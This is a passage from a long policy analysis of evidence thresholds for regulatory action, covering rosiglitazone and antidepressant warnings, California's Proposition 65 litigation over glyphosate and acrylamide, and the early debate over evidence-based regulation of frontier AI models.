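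Meanwhile, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials with 27,847 patients and published the results in May 2007. According to *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, they found that rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 per cent (odds ratio 1.43, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the interval covers the effects that fit the data reasonably well. The odds of dying from heart disease or stroke were 64 per cent higher, but this increase was not statistically significant because its interval, 0.98 to 2.74, included 1.

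*Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* notes that many of the 42 trials were unpublished. Nissen could get the results because GlaxoSmithKline, the manufacturer, had put them in an online register. It had agreed to do so in 2004 to settle a lawsuit in which New York State accused it of concealing trials of paroxetine, an antidepressant, in children. A reporting duty that arose from a case about one drug thus helped outsiders find a possible danger in another.

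The evidence had weaknesses. None of the trials was designed to study heart disease, and heart attacks were rare in them. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* points out that under other, arguably better, statistical corrections the increase in heart attacks was no longer significant. The FDA received a larger collection of 54 trials in 2010. According to *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, 15 of those trials recorded no major heart problem or stroke, and another 21 recorded them in only one arm. Analysts get different answers depending on how they count such trials. In two thirds of the 54 trials, more control patients than rosiglitazone patients dropped out. If researchers stopped following patients who dropped out, they had more time to record heart attacks in the people taking rosiglitazone. However, *Rosiglitazone*, a re-analysis of the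 trials, lists further meta-analyses by the manufacturer, the FDA, the Cochrane Collaboration and others that supported Nissen and Wolski's findings.

In July 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that the evidence indicated an increased cardiac risk, and 22 to 1 to keep the drug on the market. The votes are consistent, because advisers could believe the drug probably caused some heart attacks and still think it was worth having. Later that year the FDA added a boxed warning about myocardial ischaemia, a poor supply of blood to the heart muscle.

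RECORD compared rosiglitazone plus one of two older diabetes drugs with the two older drugs together, in 4,447 patients followed for an average of five and a half years. The main outcome, hospital admission or death from cardiovascular causes, occurred at almost the same rate in both groups (hazard ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16). The table shows how the estimates for heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths changed as evidence came in.

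| Evidence | Heart attack | Cardiovascular death |
|---|---|---|
| 42 trials (2007) | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) | 1.64 (0.98–2.74) |
| Four trials, 14,291 patients (2007) | 1.42 (1.06–1.93) | 0.90 (not significant) |
| 42 trials plus interim RECORD results | 1.35 (1.04–1.75) | 1.08 (0.78–1.51) |
| RECORD alone, final results (2009) | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) |

In September 2010, with these results available, European regulators suspended rosiglitazone and the FDA restricted it, mainly to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other drugs. The two regulators had largely the same data. Neither considered RECORD conclusive, partly because patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking, which may have affected the events they reported.

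The FDA therefore asked for an independent review. Experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute reassessed the events in the RECORD trial and confirmed the original findings, as *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports. On 25 November 2013 the FDA announced it was removing most of the restrictions. *Peroxisome proliferator-activated receptor agonists modulate neuropathic pain* attributes the change to the final RECORD results, but those results had been available since 2009, before the FDA imposed the restrictions. The FDA changed its position between 2010 and 2013 because it had more confidence in an old trial. If independent experts had checked the case records in 2009, the FDA might never have imposed the restrictions.

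RECORD shows that rosiglitazone was not much worse overall than the older drugs, but it does not show that the 2007 warning was a mistake. Its interval for heart attacks runs from a 20 per cent decrease to a 63 per cent increase, which includes Nissen and Wolski's estimate of a 43 per cent increase. There was "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with heart attacks in 2007, and arguably there still is.

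The FDA's restriction of rosiglitazone is harder to judge. It probably prevented little harm, if RECORD's results are correct. But the FDA could not know that in 2010, and the restriction did limited harm because most patients could switch to pioglitazone, a closely related drug without the same evidence of heart attack risk. The FDA may therefore have been right to restrict rosiglitazone even if the danger was probably not real. Restricting a drug with no substitute would have required stronger evidence. RECORD did not include pioglitazone, so it could not show which drug was safer. TIDE, a large trial comparing the two directly, was the test most likely to show whether the restriction was justified, but the FDA halted it in 2010 because of the safety concerns.

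The approval standard failed differently, by accepting proof that rosiglitazone lowers blood sugar. Doctors prescribe diabetes drugs partly to prevent heart disease, and nobody had tested whether this one did. In December 2008 the FDA began asking makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an increase in cardiovascular risk of more than 80 per cent before approval. If they could not also rule out an increase of more than 30 per cent, they had to run another trial after approval. RECORD's main result would have met the 30 per cent limit, but its result for heart attacks alone would not.

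### The antidepressant warning

In the preamble to its 2006 labelling rule, the FDA argued against warning too readily. It said that exaggerating a risk can discourage doctors and patients from using a beneficial drug, and that listing poorly supported dangers makes readers pay less attention to well-supported ones. The D.C. Circuit had dismissed a similar complaint about the phenol data sheet, but excessive warnings can do more harm with drugs. A patient frightened by a label may stop treatment, while a worker who reads too much about phenol will at worst ignore the sheet. The best test of the FDA's argument is a warning the agency itself ordered in 2004.

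In October 2004 the FDA told the makers of all antidepressants to add a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. According to the FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications*, the evidence came from 24 placebo-controlled trials of nine drugs, which lasted up to four months and included over 4,400 patients. About 4 per cent of patients taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent on placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. In the box, doctors were told to weigh the risk against the patient's need for treatment and to watch new patients closely. Pharmacists were to hand out a leaflet with each prescription.

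The pooled risk ratio was 1.95, with an interval of 1.28 to 2.98. Only one of the trials showed a significant increase on its own, so a regulator looking at each trial separately would probably have missed the danger. The trials were randomized, so the evidence of causation was much stronger than the reasonable-evidence standard requires. The importance of the effect was less clear, because most of the events were suicidal thoughts rather than attempts, and the researchers had not designed the trials to measure either. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, reply that suicidal thoughts predict later attempts among adolescents. They add that the absence of deaths is not very reassuring, because most trials excluded actively suicidal patients and staff saw the participants often.

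The number of adverse events also depended on who classified them. In Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in adolescents, the original article reported five suicidal events on the drug, mostly under the heading "emotional lability". Experts at Columbia University reclassified the events for the FDA without knowing which treatment each patient had received, and found eight. An independent team later found ten using the individual case forms. As with Douglas's rat livers, the recounts were possible only because someone had kept the underlying records.

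Spielmans and colleagues give a stranger example from a publicly funded trial of 439 depressed adolescents. In the first 12 weeks, 10 of the 109 patients on fluoxetine (Prozac) had a suicidal event, compared with 3 of the 112 on placebo. A later article by the trial's researchers attributed 12 events to the placebo group, but nine of these occurred in patients who had already started taking an antidepressant.

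### Did the warning do harm?

The main evidence that it did comes from Lu, Zhang and colleagues' *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (2014). They used insurance and medical records from 11 US health plans, covering about 1.1 million adolescents, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults in each quarter. They fitted a trend to the years before the FDA's first public warnings in late 2003, extended it past the boxed warning and compared it with what happened. They left out the five quarters in which the FDA issued its warnings and newspapers covered them heavily. This design, called an interrupted time series, accounts for existing trends, but it cannot separate the warning's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time.

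By the end of 2006, antidepressant use was 31.0 per cent below the projected trend among adolescents (interval 29.0 to 33.0), 24.3 per cent below among young adults and 14.5 per cent below among older adults, although the FDA had not yet extended the boxed warning to young adults and never aimed it at older ones. Lu and colleagues used hospital treatment for poisoning by psychotropic drugs, mostly tranquillisers, as a stand-in for suicide attempts. These poisonings were 21.7 per cent above trend among adolescents (4.9 to 38.5) and 33.7 per cent above among young adults (26.9 to 40.4). Suicide deaths did not change in any age group.

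The absolute changes were small. For every 100,000 adolescents, 696 fewer received an antidepressant and 2 more had a poisoning. At the rates seen in the trials, 696 fewer patients on antidepressants would mean about 14 fewer cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The warning could therefore have prevented many episodes of suicidal thinking and still caused a few more overdoses. A government would have to decide how to weigh one against the other, because it can't work that out from these studies.

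Critics mainly objected to using psychotropic drug poisonings to measure suicide attempts. Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia, told PsychiatryOnline that most suicide attempts by young people do not involve psychotropic drugs and that most such poisonings are not suicide attempts. Spielmans and colleagues point out that Lu and colleagues justified the measure by citing a validation study's finding that 79.7 per cent of these poisonings in Canada were suicide attempts. The same study found only 67.2 per cent in the United States. The measure also missed about six attempts in ten. Two of the validation study's researchers and a colleague wrote to the journal to object. According to BMJ, they argued that the evidence showed no increase in attempts or deaths after the warnings.

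An imperfect measure alone would not produce an abrupt rise, because it would have been just as imperfect before 2003. It would mislead if the mix of poisonings changed at the same time, and Olfson gave a reason to think it did, since accidental poisonings with stimulants were increasing. When Lu and colleagues counted poisonings by any drug, the increase among adolescents shrank to 13.9 per cent and the one among young adults disappeared. This counts against their interpretation, because young adults had the larger rise in psychotropic poisonings. Replying to critics, they reported that between 62 and 80 per cent of psychotropic poisonings among adolescents in three of their health plans were intentional.

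Some of the other criticisms are weaker. Spielmans and colleagues note that antidepressant use changed by less than one percentage point, but that was a large share of the roughly 2 per cent of adolescents who would have been taking antidepressants on the projected trend. They also find it illogical that less prescribing would lead to more overdoses on prescribed drugs, but someone who goes without an antidepressant can overdose on a relative's tranquillisers.

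The evidence is much weaker for an earlier, widely cited claim that the warning increased suicides. In 2007 Robert Gibbons and colleagues noted that youth suicides in the United States had risen by 14 per cent between 2003 and 2004, and they predicted a further rise in 2005. But the boxed warning came only in October 2004, and the 2005 rate was almost the same as the 2004 rate. Gibbons and colleagues also cited the Netherlands, where youth suicides rose from 34 to 51 in two years, but such small numbers vary a lot by chance. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, complain that campaigners against the warning cited several studies of this kind misleadingly.

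Britain's regulator went further. In 2003 it advised doctors not to give paroxetine, and then most similar drugs, to depressed patients under 18. Prescribing for teenagers had doubled since 1999 and fell back to the 1999 level by 2005, without any apparent effect on suicides or hospital admissions for self-harm. If losing access to antidepressants had caused many suicide attempts, the British data should have shown an increase.

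In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (2024), Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and kept the 11 with the strongest designs. Several found significant reductions in mental health care after the warnings, and the review reports that marked increases in poisonings and suicide deaths followed. Three of the reviewers, including Soumerai and Lu, had also worked on the 2014 study, which found no change in deaths, so the review is not fully independent of it. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, and the only study that measured this found no evidence that they did, which may be the review's most telling result.

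The reduction in treatment is therefore well established, the rise in suicide attempts is plausible but uncertain, and the effect on deaths is disputed. How much the lost treatment mattered depends on the drug. In 2004 only fluoxetine had FDA approval for treating depression in children, and Spielmans and colleagues report that many trials of antidepressants in young people went unpublished, probably because they had found no benefit. Missing out on fluoxetine may therefore have harmed a child much more than missing out on an ineffective drug. In the cost model, printing the warning is the smallest part of K, and lost treatment raises it. A warning that does not change how doctors monitor patients also has a low e, so the evidence threshold can be as high as for a restriction.

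### Removing a warning

The boxed warning was still in place in 2026, when the Cato Institute published a proposal to remove it from all antidepressants. The proposal argues that the warning has caused suicides among young people, and that the FDA could describe the risk elsewhere on the label. It cites hormone therapy for the menopause as a precedent. The FDA moved in late 2025 to remove most of the boxed warnings from those drugs. Much of the case for removal rests on national trends. A follow-up from the Cato Institute points to European countries where young people's antidepressant use rose by 23 to 52 per cent during the COVID-19 period while youth suicide was generally stable or falling, with exceptions that include the UK. Spielmans and colleagues cite American data in which prescriptions and youth suicides rose together. Many other things affect suicide rates, so neither comparison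 is strong evidence.

In a separate case, the FDA told Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly in January 2026 to remove warnings about suicidal thoughts from Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound (The Independent, *Popular weight-loss drugs shouldn't carry suicide warnings, FDA says*). These warnings had never been boxed. The labels had carried them since the drugs were first approved, because of reports about a variety of older weight-loss medicines (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Issues Removal of Suicidal Behavior and Ideation Warning From GLP-1 RAs*). Drugs of the same class sold for diabetes carried no such warning.

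A preliminary FDA review found no link in January 2024, but the agency kept the suicide warning because it could not rule out a small risk. According to BioSpace's *FDA Asks Novo, Lilly To Remove Suicide Warnings*, it removed the warning only after pooling more than 90 trials with nearly 108,000 patients and checking insurance claims for about 2.25 million. The FDA thus needed far more evidence to remove the warning than to impose it. That might be reasonable if the warning were harmless, but nobody seems to have measured whether it discouraged people from treatment.

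The FDA can also rewrite a boxed warning without removing it. *Strattera (Atomoxetine) Revised Label, More Clarity, But is a Warning Still Missing?*, an article on the patient website Ask Patient, reports that in June 2026 the agency approved a shorter boxed warning about suicidal thoughts in children taking atomoxetine, a drug for attention deficit disorder. The trial statistics in the old box were moved to another part of the label. The article's author thinks readers were likely to skip the old version.

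British regulators are making their antidepressant warnings more prominent. After complaints from patients and families, experts advised the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) to strengthen the wording on suicidal behaviour in the leaflets for 28 antidepressants, according to MHRA's *Patient and family experiences inform antidepressant safety information review*. *Komoly kockázatai lehetnek ennek a gyógyszernek, figyelmeztetnek az orvosok* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, reports that the leaflets will carry boxed warnings, probably from 2027, and that doctors will have to discuss the risk of suicide with patients when they start treatment or change the dose. The MHRA stressed that it does not want to reduce the use of antidepressants, and planned to test the new wording on users. Such tests can show whether people understand a warning, but not how many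 will refuse a drug that would have helped them.

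## Proposition 65: cancer warnings when the science is disputed

In November 1986, California voters approved Proposition 65, formally the Safe Drinking Water and Toxic Enforcement Act. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causes of cancer or reproductive harm. Like OSHA's old one-study rule, it requires a warning on evidence of a hazard alone, but it protects the general public and lets private citizens sue violators. Since 2018, federal judges have blocked the cancer warnings for at least four chemicals because scientists disagree about the danger, so California can now need more evidence to require a warning label than to impose a ban.

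### How a chemical gets onto the list

California must publish a list of chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer or reproductive toxicity" and update it at least once a year. The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), a state agency, maintains the list, which has about 900 entries according to the National Law Review's *Proposition 65* (2026). OEHHA's *How chemicals are added to the Proposition 65 list* describes four routes onto the list, which require quite different evidence.

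The strictest route is a listing by one of two committees of the state's own experts. Under the California Code (2018), they can list a chemical if it has been "clearly shown through scientifically valid testing" to cause cancer or reproductive harm. The committees have also named five organisations whose formal findings are enough for a listing: the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the FDA, NIOSH, the National Toxicology Program and the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC).

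A chemical can also be added to California's list of known hazards if a state or federal agency already requires a label identifying it as a cause of cancer or reproductive harm. Most chemicals that qualify this way are prescription drugs. The FDA can order a warning without proof of causation, so a drug may be listed even though nobody has established that it does harm.

Under the last route, through the state's Labor Code, California automatically lists substances that IARC identifies as causing cancer in people or animals, and OEHHA does not review the science itself. Mondaq's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings For DEA In Cosmetics* explains that this includes chemicals that IARC considers only "possibly" carcinogenic to humans, if there is sufficient evidence in animals. California at first listed only chemicals that had caused cancer in people, but a few years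 later a state court ruled that the list must also include those that cause cancer in animals. "Known to the state to cause cancer" can therefore mean that a chemical causes tumours in mice and might do so in people.

OEHHA explains that businesses also may not contaminate sources of drinking water with listed chemicals. The warning and the ban therefore share one evidence threshold, although a ban on discharges will usually cost more than a label. In the cost model, a shared threshold makes sense only if the ban also prevents correspondingly more harm. That is plausible here, because shoppers can decline to buy a labelled product but can't easily avoid tap water.

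### The burden on the business

Any business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before knowingly exposing someone in California to a listed chemical. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $2,500 a day.

Proposition 65 puts the burden of proof about a product's risk on the business, not on California. Under the California Health and Safety Code's *Exemptions from Warning Requirement* (2018), a business can avoid the warning if it shows that the exposure poses "no significant risk" to someone exposed for a lifetime. For carcinogens, the regulations define this as no more than one calculated cancer per 100,000 people. In the benzene case, OSHA had to prove that a risk was significant, and Justice Stevens gave one in a thousand as an example of a risk that a reasonable person might well consider significant. Proposition 65 requires warnings about risks up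 to 100 times smaller than that.

Studies of people cannot detect a risk that small. About two in five Americans develop cancer at some point, so a group of 100,000 people exposed for life would have roughly 40,001 cases instead of 40,000. Toxicologists must extrapolate from animals given much larger doses, and they often disagree about how.

OEHHA publishes safe levels for some chemicals, and a business can rely on these or hire its own experts to calculate a different one. But a business that stays below the level can still be sued. A private citizen can sue if no prosecutor takes up the case within 60 days of being notified, and a citizen who wins keeps a quarter of the penalty and recovers legal fees. To start a case, the citizen only has to allege credibly that the product contains some of the chemical. If the state's Attorney General thinks the case has no merit, he must tell the citizen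 so in writing, but the citizen can still go ahead.

In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025), a federal case in the Eastern District of California about acrylamide in food, the Chamber counted 686 notices of violation, 92 lawsuits and 90 settlements over the chemical since it sued in 2019. Judge Daniel Calabretta concluded that the state was in effect compelling businesses to warn whether or not their products exceeded the exemption level. The exemption was meant to limit warnings to real risks, but printing a label is usually cheaper than proving in court that one is unnecessary.

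### When the government can make a business speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from government orders to speak as well as orders to stay silent. How much the government must prove depends on the kind of speech and on what it wants someone to say.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Commercial speech, such as advertising and labels, has less protection. Courts normally apply intermediate scrutiny to it, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Central Hudson* (1980). The government must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. It needs evidence that the harm is real and that the rule will materially reduce it.

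The easiest test for the government to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells, if the disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Lower courts have since applied the test to disclosures that protect public health as well as those that prevent deception.

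In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed the *Zauderer* exception. California had required licensed clinics, including some run by opponents of abortion, to tell women that the state offered free or low-cost family planning services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the majority refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice did not concern the clinics' own services and abortion is a controversial topic. The notice then failed intermediate scrutiny because California could have advertised its services itself. The decision left open whether a scientific dispute makes a statement controversial, as a moral dispute does.

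### Glyphosate

The main ruling on that question is *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The case concerned glyphosate, the main active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. In March 2015, a group of 17 experts convened by IARC classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans", citing sufficient evidence in animals and limited evidence in people. IARC assesses hazard, not risk. OEHHA had twice concluded that glyphosate in drinking water was unlikely to present a cancer hazard. But the Labor Code route required it to list the chemical, which it did in July 2017.

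The EPA concluded that glyphosate was neither a cancer hazard nor a cancer risk. It complained that IARC had considered only some of the available studies and had included inappropriate ones on worms, fish and reptiles. Regulators in the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea also found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer in people.

Monsanto, which made Roundup, and a group of farming organisations sued in 2017. A district judge found the standard label misleading. The state responded with a series of more cautious versions, but judges rejected them all.

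| Version of the label | What it told the customer | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Glyphosate is "known to the State of California to cause cancer" | Customers do not know the special legal meaning of "known" |
| First alternative | California law lists glyphosate as causing cancer | The message is essentially the same |
| Second alternative | IARC finds a cancer hazard, while the EPA has "tentatively concluded" in a draft that there is none | It suggests that the evidence is evenly balanced or favours IARC |
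| Third alternative | California considers glyphosate a known carcinogen because of IARC's finding, and the EPA thinks it is not likely to be one | It still uses "known" and favours one side |
| OEHHA's 2022 version | IARC says probably carcinogenic, the EPA and other authorities say not likely, and the customer's risk depends on exposure | It still suggests an even split, and implies a risk that no regulator has found |

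Early in the case, the Attorney General had turned down wording similar to the second alternative because it would "dilute" the warning.

Two of the three appeals judges held that even the 2022 version did not qualify for the *Zauderer* test. They accepted that each sentence might be true, but thought the overall message to customers was that glyphosate was unsafe. They also found the label controversial, because the scientific debate was unresolved and because the companies would have to convey a message they disagreed with. Under intermediate scrutiny, the judges held that warning of a danger recognised by only a small minority of scientific bodies does not directly advance public health. They added that California could put its view on its website or pay for advertisements.

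The majority had a point about the balance of evidence. The 2022 label cited IARC, the EPA and unspecified "other authorities", so a shopper could easily have thought that regulators were evenly split. California could have fixed this by writing that almost every other regulator disagreed with IARC, but the label would still have failed, because the judges held that a genuine scientific controversy is enough on its own to rule out the easier test. The change would also have made the label less useful, since a shopper who learned that nearly all regulators saw no danger would have little reason to act differently.

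In her dissent, Judge Schroeder objected that the label consisted of five accurate sentences and disclosed the disagreement that the majority held against it. She thought the companies' own disagreement with the warning was a poor test, because every warning conflicts with a manufacturer's interest in selling its product. She would have sent the label back to the district judge, partly because the evidence against IARC's conclusion had weakened. In 2022 another panel of the same court had struck down the EPA's conclusion that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer, for lack of substantial evidence. The California Attorney General's *NAWG et al v. Rob Bonta et al Appellant Supp. Brief* (2022) had also relied on that ruling. The majority replied that the EPA stood by its conclusion and planned to explain it better.

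The EPA did not object to the final wording. According to Courthouse News, the state's lawyer told the judges that the EPA disagreed with IARC about the science but found the label's description of the EPA's position neither false nor misleading.

Schroeder also warned that companies could defeat a warning by paying for studies that cast doubt on a danger, as the tobacco industry had done. The NRDC (2021), an environmental group, made the same argument in a brief. The majority granted that the worry might have some validity but was not convinced that anyone had manufactured this dispute. That seems right for glyphosate, given how many governments agreed with the EPA, but companies still have an incentive to fund such studies. Contrary studies could not remove a warning under OSHA's one-study rule, but under the glyphosate ruling a company only has to show that reputable scientists disagree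 about whether its product is safe.

### Acrylamide and mobile phones

California had a stronger scientific case on acrylamide, which forms when people fry, roast or bake foods such as potatoes, grain and coffee. The state listed it in 1990 as an industrial chemical, twelve years before researchers discovered it in food. Three of the five authoritative bodies agree about the hazard. IARC considers acrylamide "probably carcinogenic", the EPA "likely to be carcinogenic" and the National Toxicology Program "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen".

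The dispute was about whether acrylamide raises the risk of cancer at the doses people eat. An epidemiologist hired by the California Chamber of Commerce reviewed 62 studies of people and found none showing that it did. The state's experts replied that such studies are poorly suited to answering this, because cancer can take decades to appear and people change their diets. One of them also pointed to studies that found an association with ovarian, breast and endometrial cancer. The state noted that a toxicologist on the Chamber's side had long-standing ties to the food industry. But the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society had expressed doubts similar to the Chamber's, and the FDA said in 2024 that it was not clear exactly what risk acrylamide posed to people.

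After the glyphosate ruling, OEHHA wrote a new acrylamide label, available from January 2025. It had only to state that the product can expose the customer to acrylamide and quote the finding of at least one of the three agencies word for word. The state argued that the label merely reported facts. Calabretta replied that California could not make that argument while also justifying the label by the need to warn people about cancer. He acknowledged that the state's scientific evidence had improved since the court first blocked the acrylamide warning in 2021, but found no consensus that acrylamide in food puts people at risk. On 2 May 2025 he permanently barred the state from enforcing the requirement against the Chamber and its members. The state appealed that June, and Mondaq's *Your Proposition 65 2025 "Wrapped"* reported that mediation was due in February 2026.

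This ruling arguably requires more evidence than the available science can provide. Animal studies are often the only way to detect a danger at the levels Proposition 65 covers, and the judge treated doubts about applying them to people as a reason to block the warning. If other courts follow him, many warnings that rest on animal studies will be vulnerable. California has already given up enforcing the warning for diethanolamine (DEA), an ingredient in shampoos and cosmetics. It listed DEA in 2012 after IARC called it "possibly carcinogenic". The cosmetics industry sued in March 2026, arguing that the listing rested on a single study of a strain of mice prone to cancer. The state did not contest the case. The National Law Review reports that in June it agreed to a judgment that, "based on the current state of the relevant science", it could not constitutionally enforce the warning. The judgment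 does not mention private citizens, and some are still pursuing companies over DEA.

*CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019) shows what kind of disclosure can survive a legal challenge. Berkeley, California, required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. The Ninth Circuit refused to block the notice. The majority found each sentence accurate and noted that the federal communications regulator already made phone manufacturers give customers the same information. Judge Friedland disagreed, arguing that the notice as a whole gave people the message that phones were unsafe. Four years later, the judges in the glyphosate case adopted her approach of looking at the overall message, but they treated Berkeley's notice as different because it only repeated an undisputed federal requirement.

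San Francisco required a fact sheet stating that the World Health Organization had classified radio-frequency energy as a possible carcinogen. This was true, but a district judge blocked the fact sheet in 2011 because it gave the impression that phones were dangerous and unregulated, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2012. The fact sheet reported a scientific finding and left customers to draw an alarming conclusion, whereas Berkeley's notice explained what a rule said and how customers might exceed its limit.

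These cases complicate the distinction between a report and a warning. "IARC has found that glyphosate is probably carcinogenic" has the form of a report, because it is true whether or not glyphosate causes cancer. But on a product label under the word "WARNING", it works as a warning, and judges evaluate it as one. Rules that require a company to disclose figures about its own activities are easier to defend in court. In November 2026, for example, the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report their direct emissions but not their climate-related financial risks, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). By the same reasoning, a rule requiring a developer to publish how many volunteers passed the virus problems would probably be easier to defend than one requiring it to tell customers that some experts consider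 its model dangerous.

Under the glyphosate ruling, California needs stronger evidence to require a warning than to restrict discharges, which reverses the usual order. A California court had already upheld the listing, and the federal injunction covers only the duty to warn. California therefore cannot make companies tell customers about IARC's finding, but the same finding still triggers the ban on contaminating drinking water with glyphosate. The First Amendment protects a company from having to say something disputed, but not from limits on what it discharges. In the cost model, a cheap label can be worthwhile even if the hazard is probably not real. The *Zauderer* test, as the Ninth Circuit applies it, does not allow that trade-off, because it depends on whether scientists agree and not on how bad the harm would be. The judges left open whether an extremely strong public interest could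 ever justify compelling an accurate but controversial statement.

### Do the warnings work?

Neither the glyphosate opinion nor the acrylamide opinion cites a measurement of how the warnings affect customers or products. In 2003, OEHHA considered exempting chemicals that form during cooking. It acknowledged that acrylamide warnings might put people off foods they need for a balanced diet and might cause "warning fatigue", but it did not adopt the exemption. In the Berkeley case, Friedland compared giving too many warnings about minor risks to "crying wolf", because people stop believing warnings in general. The FDA raised the same two concerns as OEHHA about drug labels in 2006.

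The labels give customers little information about the risk. At the time of the glyphosate ruling, a business could use a short version that had a yellow triangle, the words "WARNING" and "Cancer", and a web address, without naming the chemical. Even the full version does not state the dose or the size of the risk, so a customer cannot tell a product that would cause one cancer per 100,000 people from one that would cause a hundred.

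The warnings could reduce exposure even if nobody read them, because a company can avoid the label by using less of the chemical. In the cost model, much of the label's effectiveness might therefore come from manufacturers rather than customers. The Chamber of Commerce gave this some support when it complained that acrylamide settlements were forcing companies either to print alarming warnings or to "needlessly reformulate their products". The Chamber had an interest in stressing the burden, and it did not say how many products had changed. The changes may not have been needless either, since the FDA recommends that food companies reduce acrylamide.

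This possibility weakens the judges' suggestion that California could use a website or an advertising campaign instead. Those could inform the public but wouldn't give a manufacturer the same reason to change a particular product. Researchers could test the effect by measuring acrylamide in the same brands before and after a settlement and comparing them with similar brands sold only in other states. They could not realistically count the cancers avoided, because the law covers risks too small for studies of people to detect.

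## The argument over evidence-based AI policy

Since 2024, researchers, investors and legislators have disagreed about whether governments should wait for better evidence before regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of them want developers to disclose more, and they disagree mainly about what would justify a restriction. When OSHA and the FDA argued about evidence, they usually had data on people who had become sick, but nobody has yet recorded mass casualties from a frontier model.

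### A high bar for "highly committal" policy

In September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, 17 academics, including Bommasani and Arora, published a joint statement titled *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard", and that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They wanted governments to start with research, more transparency from developers, and an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real misuse.

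The statement defines neither phrase. "Committal" presumably describes measures that are costly or hard to undo, and in the cost model a higher cost K raises the evidence threshold. But the threshold also depends on the size of the harm. With the larger harm in the earlier example, the restriction was justified at a probability of 0.0025. If a "high evidentiary standard" meant showing that the danger is more likely than not, it would be 200 times too strict in that case. Bommasani and colleagues list extreme risks among those that need study, but they don't discuss whether the standard should drop as the possible harm grows.

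They also complain that the thresholds for training compute (the computing power used to train a model) in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order lack solid evidence, and they ask for more rigorous studies. Because these thresholds often determine which companies have to disclose anything, waiting for those studies could delay even the transparency they want. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a convincing reply. If a registration rule covers too many models, some companies do unnecessary paperwork. A rule that stops deployment needs a more careful analysis of costs and benefits, but until governments can evaluate models well themselves, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies.

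### Marginal risk

Bommasani and colleagues want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines, as the test with the 100 volunteers does. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, proposes a stricter rule based on the same idea. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI, and that talk of those risks still rests on "research questions and hypotheticals".

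This rule covers all new AI regulation, so it would delay disclosure duties as well as bans. Casado also uses "marginal risk" to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy, whereas Bommasani and colleagues use it to mean an additional amount of risk. If a model doubled the number of people who could grow a dangerous virus, Casado's definition might exclude the added risk because the danger is not new.

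His evidence is that earlier alarms proved false. Many people thought OpenAI's language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but by the end of 2024 far more powerful models had been in use for years with, he says, minimal effects on security threats. He also knew of no meaningful case of a deepfake skewing the 2024 US presidential election. This is fair evidence against those predictions, but much weaker evidence about future models. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the disaster of 1986. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, nine successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent per flight. Challenger was at least the same vehicle each time, while a new model may be able to do things that the last one could not.

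### What governments miss by waiting

Casper and colleagues oppose a high bar mainly because they think the existing evidence is biased. Some dangers are harder to measure than others, so a government that acts only on what researchers have measured will neglect the rest. For example, developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly offensive statements about a group of people, but the training leaves subtler biased associations in place. Researchers who reviewed tests meant to measure harmlessness found that many mostly reflected how capable a model was.

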